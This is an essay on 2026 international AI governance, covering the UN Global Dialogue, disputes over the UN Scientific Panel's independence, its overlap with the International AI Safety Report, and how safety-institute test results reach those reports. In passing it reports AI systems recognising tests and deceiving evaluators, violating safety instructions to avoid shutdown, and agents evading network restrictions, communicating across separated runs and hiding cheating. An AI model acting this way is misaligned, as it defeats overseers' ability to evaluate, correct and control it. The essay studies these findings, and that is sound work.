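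The submissions were voluntary, so they are weak evidence of what the world's governments or civil society groups think. The split is still plausible, because most governments have no frontier developer in their country, and a shortage of computing power is a more immediate problem for them than a dangerous model. But the split may be narrower than it looks. Maria Ressa, the Philippine journalist who co-chairs the UN Panel with Bengio, told the ministers in Geneva that most of their countries could not yet test or audit these systems, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. For such a country, capacity-building is partly a safety measure. The two priorities still compete for money, because a data centre for local companies does not give a government staff who can test a model.

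At the closing session of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a co-chair reported more than 4,200 registered participants from 1,800 organisations and nearly 170 states, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* later gave lower figures of more than 3,000 participants, 163 national delegations, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations. The figures probably differ because the first set counts people who registered and the second counts those who attended. The United States attended at working level, although Aneja and Gupta write of its absence. Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, gave a speech on AI adoption and economic growth.

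The co-chairs organised the discussion around four themes: the opportunities and wider implications of AI, the divide between countries with and without AI capacity, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights together with human oversight. A final plenary, the "Dialogue of Dialogues", dealt with how the many existing initiatives relate to one another.

The UN Panel spoke on the first morning, five days after its preliminary report came out on 1 July. Ressa said the members had written the report in about six weeks. Seven working groups presented their findings in turn. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). According to Tanner and colleagues' summary of the preliminary report, the United States holds roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. They also report that the length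 of the software tasks agents can handle is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind.

The first working group reported that safety checks rely on developers' goodwill and on information that only the developers hold, that models have memorised the answers to public tests, and that some advanced systems can tell when someone is testing them and behave deceptively to pass. The assessors were warning the negotiators not to rely too much on the testers. It is useful for a separate scientific body to give this warning, because a safety institute would find it awkward to say about its own work.

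In his opening speech, Guterres asked for "common baselines for frontier systems, common methods to evaluate and verify risks". He had said in India that with guidance from the Panel and the Dialogue "we can align our technical baselines", as quoted in Open's *Guterres Urges Science-Led Global Cooperation, Calls for Facts Over Hype*. Guterres heads the political organisation but was asking for technical content, and in Geneva he did not say who should write it. A UN body that drafted its own evaluation methods would repeat the Network's work, whereas more countries could use the Network's methods if the Dialogue endorsed or amended them.

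Rebecca Finlay and Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, led the Geneva discussions on safety and prefer to build on existing texts. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay and Bogantes Zamora, 2026) proposes a common safety baseline made from the OECD principles, the Hiroshima code of conduct, the commitments that companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, UNESCO's recommendation and existing engineering standards. It also proposes that independent testers check new systems against agreed thresholds before release. Setting those thresholds would be a political decision that needs technical advice, and the layered model has no obvious place for it.

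In January, the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) had warned that the meeting must not shrink to "two days of scripted national statements". National statements ran from the first day into the second, and at the close one of the co-chairs hoped for more time to hear every speaker. The statements did show where governments differ, and EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compares several of them. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in international human rights law, while the statements of Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. The recurring theme was access to the technology.

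The co-chairs published their summary in September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists its four areas of "emerging convergence":

- AI holds promise for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Divides in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills persist, and narrowing them needs sustained investment and cooperation.
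- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, must be considered at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government or company can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive platform for making existing initiatives more coherent.

Capacity features in the first two areas. No area is devoted to the safety of frontier models, which most of the non-government groups had ranked first, or to the common testing methods that Guterres asked for. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, civil society groups had wanted the summary to include outright prohibitions, such as those on mass biometric surveillance and on AI that makes biological or nuclear threats worse. The four areas contain no such prohibitions. The co-chairs noted that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

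The events in Geneva only partly support the third premise. The Panel presented its findings to all the delegations at once, which no earlier body had managed on this scale. But Finlay and Bogantes Zamora, who were well placed to know, write that scientists and diplomats are still on separate tracks with "no structured way to talk to one another". A delegation with five days to read the report could hardly have changed its instructions in response. There was also nothing to negotiate, since the only product was a summary written by the co-chairs. How well results pass from the testers to the scientists is a separate problem, which depends on what the safety institutes are willing to publish.

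### The "common understandings" of 2027

Negotiations start with the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the President of the General Assembly appointed the meeting's co-chairs, ambassadors Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, on 16 October 2026. The Panel's next annual report is meant to inform the session.

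The new co-chairs have a harder task than their predecessors, because they must hold the consultations in which governments agree on the "common understandings" for the September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact. An understanding about priorities would name the subjects that deserve international work and need not oblige anyone to do it. Even so, governments must settle at least some of their disagreements to agree on the text, whereas in Geneva the co-chairs could record disagreements and move on.

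Only governments will take part in these consultations. Companies, researchers and civil society groups can speak at the Dialogue, but they won't take part in agreeing the text. Since governments put capacity-building first and the other groups mostly put safety first, safety could easily become a lower priority. According to the EJIL: Talk! article, universal access to AI is the one theme on which the UN could deliver commitments, which also suggests that safety could receive less attention.

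The Panel's report could correct for this if it arrives early enough. The 2026 report came out less than a week before the Dialogue. On the same schedule, the next one would come out at the end of April 2027, when governments may already have settled most of the wording. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora want the Panel to have a formal channel into the negotiations before May. The Center on International Cooperation suggests that the co-chairs use the Panel's work to structure the consultations. Either would help more than having the Panel present again on the opening morning.

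Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which experts expected little from the General Assembly in September 2026 unless the United States and China cooperated on specific issues. One expert thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions. Aneja and Gupta want the Dialogue to move towards mandatory disclosure and enforceable limits, but accept that the UN lacks the authority to turn talk into binding commitments. That lack of authority seems decisive for 2027, because governments that have not yet agreed on priorities will not agree on how to enforce them.

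### The dispute over the Panel's independence

The fourth premise, that separation protects the science, is the most contested. The UN Panel protects its science mainly through a rule against giving policy advice. According to UN News (2026), the Panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy". Bengio and Ressa followed this rule in Geneva and told delegates that decisions were theirs to make. According to Tanner and colleagues, the reason was that recommendations would politicise the Panel's role as a source of evidence.

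In the same speech, Bengio gave his own opinion that the present path of AI development was seriously dangerous and that member states needed to wake up. In September he went further at a high-level meeting of the UN Security Council, calling for a shared system for reporting AI incidents and for international agreements on AI that is safe by design, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). This does not seem to break the rule, because the rule covers the Panel's work and members serve in a personal capacity. But he is a co-chair of the Panel, and a diplomat who dislikes the policies he recommended to the Security Council may discount the science too.

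Tony Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in June 2026, before the preliminary report came out, describes the underlying problem as balancing political legitimacy with scientific credibility. Giving governments a say in a scientific body makes them trust it more but makes scientists trust it less. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) deals with this by giving each side a defined role. Governments help to choose the questions and approve the summary for policymakers, while experts assess the evidence and write the reports. This process is slow, and each IPCC cycle takes six to seven years. The UN Panel has to report every year, and its thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

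Oweke had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, and his account of how governments designed the Panel is the most informative part of the article. The developing countries wanted governments to guide the Panel only lightly but have more influence over the choice of experts. Rich countries opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone agreed on keeping technology companies at a distance, yet four of the Panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution that did not settle how the Panel would make its own rules.

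Three weeks after the article, the Panel had a report that critics could examine. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) argues that the report fails to show independence from either states or industry. Tucker and colleagues found no evidence of capture, but they object that outsiders can't check. The report names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions, and it contains no declarations of members' individual interests. It warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet it relies heavily on developers' evidence for its claims about what AI can do.

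These criticisms aren't equally strong. Any scientific review of frontier AI will rely on developers' data, because developers have most of it, so the fair demand is that the Panel explain how it discounts such evidence. Tucker and colleagues also find it suspicious that the report concentrates on frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which some of the Panel's most prominent members study. This focus could reflect those members' influence or a judgement that these subjects are the most important. As the critics themselves say, readers can't tell which unless the Panel explains how it chose its topics.

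Tucker and colleagues make a more serious point about disagreement. Ressa presented the report as the minimum on which all 40 members agreed, and said that the most contested findings had needed the most evidence. The report itself notes that "no member endorses every point". It is hard to see how both statements can be strictly true, and Tucker and colleagues ask the Panel to publish its threshold for consensus. The threshold matters because four of the members are industry employees. Under majority voting, they would have a tenth of the votes. If the Panel needs near-unanimity, they can soften a finding by holding out together, as can any other small group. Readers who see only the agreed text cannot tell whether that happened.

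Besides a published method, Tucker and colleagues want records of the Panel's deliberations, an open account of disagreements, and a standing committee on conflicts of interest that can make members step aside. They would also pool donations so that no single government pays for a particular report, and separate the scientific work from the secretariat. Co-author Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, so the proposals do not reflect opposition to its existence.

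The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* would have let an advisory council add dissenting footnotes to the annual report, amend its wording by a two-thirds majority, and approve the final version, in order to win political support for the findings. Governments find it harder to dismiss a text they have approved, which is one advantage the IPCC has over the UN Panel. The drawback is that the council would make the most amendments to the findings that governments like least.

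The separation between scientific assessment and political negotiation may be weakest at the secretariat. According to Oweke, governments were unwilling to entrust support for the Panel to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and wanted to draw on a wider group of UN agencies. But Tucker and colleagues report that the Panel's secretariat is in that office, which also has a policy mandate. Amandeep Singh Gill, who heads the office, said in Geneva that it was preparing to take over coordinating the Dialogue for 2027. Unless this arrangement changes, the same office will support the scientists and organise the political meeting in the year when governments negotiate their first agreed text.

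## Whether two scientific reports on AI duplicate each other

Governments received two international reviews of AI research in 2026: the second edition of the Safety Report, published on 3 February, and the UN Panel's Preliminary Report, published on 1 July. Both summarise other people's research and leave policy to governments. Yoshua Bengio chaired the Safety Report and co-chaired the UN Panel. Of all the AI bodies' products, these two seem the most likely to duplicate each other.

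### Scope, authors and review

The Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. In his foreword, Bengio explains that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report would complement the UN Panel. The Panel had barely formed by then. According to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, Guterres announced its 40 names on 4 February, the day after the Safety Report came out.

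The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) has a much wider scope than the Safety Report. Its seven domains include health, education, jobs, human rights and child safety as well as the technology itself, and it covers benefits alongside harms. General-purpose AI is still its main topic, so the two reports share a subject, but they differ greatly in depth. According to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the Safety Report has 220 pages and 1,451 references, nearly four times as many of each as the Panel's report.

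| | Safety Report 2026 | UN Panel's Preliminary Report |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 3 February 2026 | 1 July 2026 |
| Length | 220 pages, 1,451 references | 58 pages, 386 references |
| Subject | Frontier capabilities, emerging risks and their management | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in seven domains |
| Authors | A chair and a writing team of more than 30 | 40 members appointed by the General Assembly |
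| Outside review | Subject experts, government nominees, senior advisers, industry, civil society | None described; consultation to follow |
| Time taken | About a year, including planning | About three months |
| Updates | Key Updates in October and November 2025 | Thematic briefs, the first in September 2026 |
| Formal audience | None | Global Dialogue and General Assembly |

Governments were involved in both reports, but at different stages. For the Safety Report, they nominate advisers, who comment on a draft that the writers control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists nominees from 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU. The United States isn't among the 29, although many of the writers and reviewers work at American institutions. For the UN Panel, governments approved the authors, whom Guterres had chosen from more than 2,600 applicants.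 The 40 members come from 37 countries, eight of them African. The Safety Report's advisers include nominees from three African countries: Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda.

The Safety Report received far more review than the Panel's report. Subject experts read early drafts, then the advisers, civil society organisations, a group of senior researchers and 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, read a consolidated draft. Companies can correct mistakes about their own systems, but they can also press for kinder wording. The Panel met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. It presents its report as a basis for consulting outside experts later. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had suggested standing councils through which industry and civil society could advise the Panel.

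Disagreement is also easier to see in the Safety Report, at least under its rules, than in the Panel's text, which records no individual dissent. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) says that the writers should explain where and why experts disagree, and that the report can note dissenting views. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) recounts that Ireland's adviser used the provision for dissent in the interim edition to object that the tone was "excessively negative".

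Nobody has to act on either report, but governments will find the one from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI harder to avoid. The Panel must present its annual report at the Global Dialogue, which most of the world's governments attend. The Safety Report depends more on its advisers, who are to promote the findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. The Panel's *Preliminary Report* page offers the summary in the six official UN languages but the full text only in English and French. Delegations that work in Spanish or Arabic therefore had only the three-page summary in their own language when they went to Geneva.

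### Capabilities, evaluations and loss of control

The reports agree on the pace of capability growth. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. The length of these tasks therefore at least tripled in a year, which means it doubled every seven and a half months or faster. In July the Panel cited a doubling time of four to seven months.

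The Panel also had newer evidence. Top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written to be hard for general-purpose models, had risen from 8 to 45 percent in 16 months. After developers of the Firefox browser began using advanced models to look for flaws, they fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025. A report published in February could not have included the April figure, so a second report five months later was useful even where it reached the same conclusion.

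The two reports treat the future differently. In the Safety Report, progress to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically. The report draws on forecasting work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. The Panel mentions shortages of energy and data, but its sketch of possible trajectories goes from early agents to self-improving ones, with no plateau and no probabilities for the stages. A finance ministry planning for several outcomes would find the Safety Report more useful.

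Both reports warn that evaluation results are becoming less reliable because models can often detect when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues add that models exploit loopholes in evaluations, so evaluators could miss dangerous capabilities before release. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists more problems, including tests that have become too easy. It recommends no single remedy but describes several responses, including tracking models after release and giving trusted evaluators deeper access to them. It also argues that evaluators should test the deployed system, with its tools and users, rather than the model alone.

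Some of this agreement arises because the Panel relied on the Safety Report. The Panel cites it as the source for the statement, which its working group took to Geneva, that assurance of safety largely depends on developers' goodwill. It also cites the Safety Report in six other passages, including those on the "evidence dilemma" facing policymakers, who may have to act before the evidence is clear. A government that read the remark about goodwill in both reports would therefore have only one assessment of the matter. On other points the Panel did its own reading, and it cites the underlying research for the claim that models recognise when they are being tested.

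The two reports overlap most on loss of control, which the Panel defines as people no longer being able to dependably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. The Safety Report covers this in eight pages of its chapter on malfunctions. The Panel's Preliminary Report has one paragraph under that heading and remarks elsewhere. It finds no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and cites laboratory cases in which AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. In July, the reports therefore divided the subject roughly as Bengio's foreword had promised, with the Safety Report covering frontier risks in detail and the Preliminary Report summarizing them.

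The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI changed this in September with its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, which dealt entirely with loss of control and drew on the incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face. According to the brief, agents in OpenAI's training and evaluations got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. The Panel concluded that stopping these agents does not show that humans will keep control of more capable ones. It did not estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen.

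Two months earlier, the Panel had named the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments as possible subjects for briefs. It had also left room for pressing matters, and this incident was one. The February Safety Report could not have covered the incident, which happened between May and July. Still, the Safety Report had given up subjects to make room for the Panel, and the Panel then devoted its first brief to the Safety Report's central subject.

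Some earlier critics of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI object to its choice of incident for other reasons. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, ask why the Panel picked this one. They argue that it treats a company's careless engineering as a flaw in the model and gives too little weight to making the company legally liable. The first charge is overstated, because the Panel named neglected cybersecurity practices as the immediate lesson, though it called the agents' goals the graver concern. The point about liability is stronger, and it is also relevant to duplication. The Panel, whose members were chosen partly for their expertise in policy and ethics, could have put more effort into who should pay for such damage and less into the technical account of misalignment that readers already expect from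 the Safety Report.

### What only one report covers

Much of the Preliminary Report has no counterpart in the current Safety Report. On child safety, the Preliminary Report cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images manipulated into sexualised deepfakes. The Safety Report covers AI-generated intimate imagery as a form of criminal misuse but does not address children's rights. The Preliminary Report also discusses privacy, discrimination and access to justice as human rights questions, and has a separate domain for information and democracy.

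The two reports differ most in how they treat the development divide. The Panel argues that a country can have access to AI but lack influence over how companies build it. It cites a UN finding that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in major discussions of AI governance. Language is one of its main examples. Machine translation into Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The Safety Report notes that adoption is uneven and probably below 10 percent in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, but it focuses on what the most capable systems can do.

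The Safety Report's distinctive part is its chapter on managing risks, which fills about 50 of its 220 pages. The chapter covers companies' risk practices, technical safeguards, models whose weights anyone can download, and ways to make society more resilient. The report also has a full section on biological and chemical risks. The Panel lists malicious use of these technologies among the questions on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, and its mandate excludes military matters. An official writing rules for frontier developers could not use the Panel's report in place of the Safety Report.

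### Bengio's two roles and the other shared contributors

Three people are named in the contributor lists of both reports: Bengio, Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany. Ludermir and Schölkopf were senior advisers to the Safety Report and sit on the UN Panel. The number could be higher, because the Safety Report lists its government nominees by country and names them on a separate page. Google DeepMind and Microsoft both reviewed the Safety Report, and each employs a member of the Panel, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*.

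An overlap of three out of 40 is small, and the difficulty is that Bengio leads both teams. This does help coordination, because he knows what both teams are working on, can keep them from commissioning the same review twice, and can tell the Panel what evidence has changed. The decision to narrow the Safety Report shows that he was thinking about the division of work before the Panel first met.

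This overlap also weakens the reports as checks on each other, because the same person helps decide in both what counts as important and how strong the evidence is. If the Safety Report had overstated how often models deceive their testers, a separate panel might notice. A panel that starts from the Safety Report's account, under a co-chair who has already approved it, is less likely to. Governments should therefore treat the reports' agreement on frontier risks as somewhat stronger evidence than one report alone, but much weaker than agreement between two independent reports.

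How far the UN Panel's report duplicates the Safety Report depends on the Panel's 39 members other than Bengio, who include specialists with no part in the Safety Report and a co-chair, Ressa, with different interests. When the Preliminary Report came out, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio stressed that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it grows more capable. Ressa warned that whatever is pushing AI forward will not be what brings people its benefits. The Panel has not published a list of the points on which it disagrees with the Safety Report. It could make more of its members' variety by doing so, and by having members with no role in the Safety Report lead its work on frontier risks.

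### The four questions applied

Both bodies assess existing research, but whether one report could replace the other depends on what the reader needs. A minister who wants two pages on how fast AI is improving could use either. A regulator who wants to compare safeguards needs the Safety Report, and an education ministry needs the Panel's report.

The two reports partly cover the same subjects. The Panel's sections on capabilities, evaluation, agents and security take up about 11 of its 31 pages of findings, and the Safety Report covers these topics in more depth. The rest of the Panel's findings deal mainly with AI's effects on particular groups and countries, or with the distribution of the technology. The September brief added to the overlap.

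Britain and Japan nominated advisers to the Safety Report and took part in the Assembly that appointed the Panel, so for them the frontier sections of the Panel's report come close to duplication. Senegal has a national on the Panel but no nominee among the Safety Report's advisers, and its government may reasonably put more trust in the Panel's report, whose authors it helped to appoint. China has a nominee among the Safety Report's advisers and two nationals on the Panel, so neither report is confined to Western governments and their allies.

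Without the Safety Report, governments would lose its longer treatment of risk management and its scenarios to 2030, and the Panel would lose a source that it relies on in seven places. Most countries would lose more if the Panel ended, because it is the only standing scientific assessment of AI in which they have a formal part, and its material on languages, children and development would go too. The reports therefore mostly specialize, and the Panel already uses the Safety Report's results, as specialization requires. They partly duplicate each other on frontier risks, but this overlap has only modest value as a second check.

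### Plans for the division of work

In August 2024, before the Panel existed, Pouget and colleagues proposed having two reports. Their paper followed a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Oxford's AI governance programme held that July. They argued that no single process could be fast, technically deep and politically inclusive at once, because involving more governments takes time and gives them more chances to dilute the findings.

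Under this plan, the UN would produce a broad report every few years, with governments involved in the drafting as they are at the IPCC. A separate body of independent scientists would report at least once a year on advanced AI alone. This body would need a permanent host, and Pouget and colleagues assessed three candidates. The OECD had the best record of producing such reports, but its membership was too narrow. The safety institutes knew the technology but were young and represented few countries. The International Science Council, a non-governmental body of scientific organisations, was more inclusive and independent but had less reliable funding.

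They wanted the reports to be linked without depending on each other. The UN could formally request the independent report as an input, and the two could share events, advisers or staff. They warned that if the UN used the independent report as its only source on advanced AI, some member states might feel excluded and reject the result.

Governments followed only part of this plan. The Safety Report kept its independence and became narrower, but it still has no permanent home. AISI shares the secretariat with Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. The UN created an annual report that scientists write without government approval of the text. Pouget and colleagues had advised against a purely scientific process at the UN, arguing that it could weaken the content on AI risks and still lack the political support that comes from involving governments. The first concern looks wrong so far, since the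 Panel gives catastrophic risk a lot of attention. But by choosing a scientific panel that reports every year, governments made the UN report much more like the Safety Report than it would have been under the 2024 plan.

Both reports also have updates between editions. The first Key Update to the Safety Report, in October 2025, covered reasoning models and new evidence of problems in monitoring and controlling AI, according to the encyclopedia article *International AI Safety Report*. The report's Office of the Chair announced another the following month in *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. These updates and the Panel's briefs are the products most likely to duplicate each other, because both teams will want to respond to the same events. The teams could agree on who covers which subject with little effort.

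It is unclear how long there will be two reports to coordinate. As of early December 2026, the organisers of the Safety Report do not seem to have announced a 2027 edition. This is weak evidence that the report is ending, since they may be preparing an edition they have not yet announced. Planning for the 2026 edition began in February 2025, so a third edition on the same schedule would now be close to completion. In the 2026 edition, the British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, reaffirmed support for international scientific collaboration and for AISI but did not commit to another report.

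If the Safety Report has lapsed by the New York Dialogue in May 2027, the Panel's next annual report will have to provide the technical depth that the Panel can now take from elsewhere. Pouget and colleagues thought a UN-led report would probably be the most viable if only one could survive. But they doubted the UN could match a dedicated outside body on advanced AI, partly because it had no secretariat with AISI's technical knowledge.

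## How government test results reach the scientific reports

The two scientific reports review research and do not test models. A safety institute's result reaches them only if a developer gives the institute access to a model, the institute tests the model and publishes the result, and an author finds and cites it. Governments then read the report, or more often its summary. Some information is lost at every step, occasionally for good reasons.

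### Access to the model

An institute can test some models without asking anyone. If a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine its answers), anyone with enough computing power can download and run the model. For other models, the institute needs the developer's cooperation, especially before release.

In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. That November, the American and British institutes published the results of a joint test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about four weeks after the model came out. This is close to the ideal, because any report author could soon read what two governments had found about a named model.

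But agreements like these are voluntary, so a developer can decline or offer less. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that the law requires some disclosures, but that government experts mainly receive the test data that "developers choose to share". It also reports that private companies produced 91 percent of notable AI models in 2025, so institutes have few models from universities or governments to study instead.

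Testers also have different levels of access to models. A tester with an ordinary customer's access can ask questions and read the answers. The Panel describes a newer method, in which researchers train a second program to judge from a model's internal activity whether the model is being honest. Outsiders can check such a program on a closed model only if the developer lets them see that activity. An institute without this access may truthfully report that it found no deception, even though it could not use one of the more promising methods for detecting it.

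The information authors lose at this step is hard to notice, because a list of references does not show which models no institute was able to test.

### Choosing and running the tests

Institutes can't test everything, so what they choose to test determines what evidence exists. AISI summarises the French institute's advice for evaluators with limited time, money and access. The French institute recommends that they first ask what decision the work will inform, who will make it, and which results would change the next step. It then recommends starting with light tests and going deeper only where these show a signal.

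This is good advice for a national institute, but the decisions are usually its own government's. A report for the whole world therefore reflects the priorities of the few governments that have institutes. If British ministers worry about cyberattacks, for example, the report will include evidence about them. Nobody has the same reason to test medical advice in Tigrinya, which is spoken in Eritrea and Ethiopia, because neither country has an institute in the Network.

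The Network's joint testing exercises have partly solved this problem, because several countries took part and the tests covered more languages. The first three are described below.

| Exercise | Models | What the institutes tested | Main lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024, by the US, Britain and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Academic knowledge, invented answers about a supplied text, performance in several languages | Small differences in method can change the results |
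| Early 2025, led by Singapore | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Safeguards in ten languages against five kinds of harm | Safeguards vary by language and by harm; automated graders and people don't always agree |
| July 2025, led by Singapore and Britain | Open-weight and closed models | Agents' handling of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity tasks | Mostly lessons about how to test agents |

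The second exercise is the most relevant to a global report. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and ran them in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The prompts concerned privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Both a language model and human reviewers graded the answers, so the institutes could tell that an automated grader may be less reliable in some languages than in others.

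All the models in the first two exercises had open weights. This made cooperation simpler, because no developer had to let nine or ten governments examine its product, but the institutes learned nothing directly about the closed models that most concern them. The main purpose of the exercises was to improve methods, and according to the account of the third, it focused on problems of testing rather than on what the models could do. The exercises give scientists little evidence of danger but are more useful for judging how far to trust a score, because they show that a gap between two institutes' results may come from the testers rather than the model.

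### What the institutes publish

The consensus points that AISI published in February 2026 call for a repeatable method, a separate description of each evaluation, an estimate of the uncertainty in the results, and headline findings that a non-specialist can understand. All of this would help people writing a scientific report. The Network's members had not agreed on how flexible a standard reporting template should be, or on whether every evaluation needs a risk model, which is an account of how the ability under test could lead to real-world harm. Where an institute gives no such account, report writers have to supply the link themselves.

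According to AISI, the Canadian institute argued for maximum transparency about an evaluation's purpose and methodology, and "selective disclosure" of dangerous details. Evaluators would withhold sensitive test data on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, along with what they learned about getting around safeguards.

The Canadian institute gives two reasons for withholding these details. The first is misuse, since a good set of questions about building a weapon is partly a guide to building it. The second is contamination. If test questions become public, a developer may train a model on them, perhaps by accident, and the model's score will rise without any real gain in ability. Contamination is a concern for harmless tests too, for as long as anyone wants to use them.

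Selective disclosure seems the right default, but when a test is secret, the scientific reports' authors can cite the score without being able to judge whether the questions measure what the institute thinks they measure. A second institute in the Network could examine the questions in confidence and publish its opinion, which would give outsiders some assurance without exposing the test.

An institute can also keep its test tasks secret and still report how many there were. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a model completes 12 of 40 secret tasks, or 30 percent. With so few tasks, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. If the next model completes 16 tasks, or 40 percent, the rise could easily be chance, but an author who knows only the two percentages will probably describe it as progress.

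An institute's choice of which results to publish matters as much as how it describes them. Suppose institutes run 20 tests, get alarming results in eight, and publish all the reassuring results but only half of the alarming ones. Authors will then see four alarming results among 16, or 25 percent, when the true share is 40 percent. The opposite distortion is also possible, because an institute that needs attention or funding has a reason to publish its most striking findings. Readers could estimate the effect if institutes published a count of the tests they had run, even without the results.

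US Executive Order 14409 may make some American findings harder for report authors to use, because its designation process is classified. Authors without security clearance can't read classified findings, and those with clearance can't cite them in a public report. Classification can also hide the fact that a test took place, in which case authors couldn't tell an untested model from one the government had tested and found dangerous. How much information they lose will depend on whether the government releases unclassified versions.

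Publication dates can keep test results out of the scientific reports, even when an institute wants them widely read. The British institute's Frontier AI Trends Report, which draws on about two years of its tests, came out in December 2025. Among its findings were that models could complete apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024, and that testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined. Bengio and colleagues describe the Safety Report of February 2026 as drawing on evidence published before December 2025, with some exceptions, such as OECD scenarios dated 2026. The institute's broadest collection of results missed this normal deadline by a few weeks, while its own staff were helping to run the Safety Report's secretariat.

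### What the authors cite

The UN Panel's reference list has 386 entries, none of which is a test report published under a safety institute's name. Three of the listed papers, one of which appears twice, have authors from the British institute. The list names no other safety institute.

| Source in the Panel's reference list | Number |
|---|---|
| Test reports in the name of any safety institute | 0 |
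| Research papers with staff of the British institute among the authors | 3 |
| Editions and updates of the Safety Report | 2 |

The last row matters because some institute results may have reached the Panel through the Safety Report. A reader who follows a citation to the Safety Report finds another review, and has to search its sources to learn who ran the test.

The Panel treats the three papers with British staff differently. *Chain of thought monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) discusses whether people can supervise a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before answering. It is mainly an argument about a method, and the Panel uses it as one, calling the approach promising as long as the written reasoning is faithful and readable.

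*Measuring AI agents' progress on multi-step cyber attack scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which seven models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. With the same computing budget, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for a model from August 2024 to 9.8 for one from February 2026. The best single attempt reached step 22.

None of these numbers is in the Panel's report, which cites the paper only for the observation that evaluation practices are "shifting from static towards dynamic, execution-based environments". The Panel instead uses a company's results to describe what models can do in cybersecurity. It says that models found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and scored 83.1 percent on a public benchmark called CyberGym. Its sources for this are Anthropic's announcement and an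 account by a team at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox.

The choice is understandable, because the company's evidence is newer and arguably more dramatic. But a list of flaws that a model found shows only its successes. The institute gave several models the same task, so readers can see both the trend and where the models got stuck. A government trying to judge how much time it has to protect its networks needs the institute's kind of evidence at least as much as the company's.

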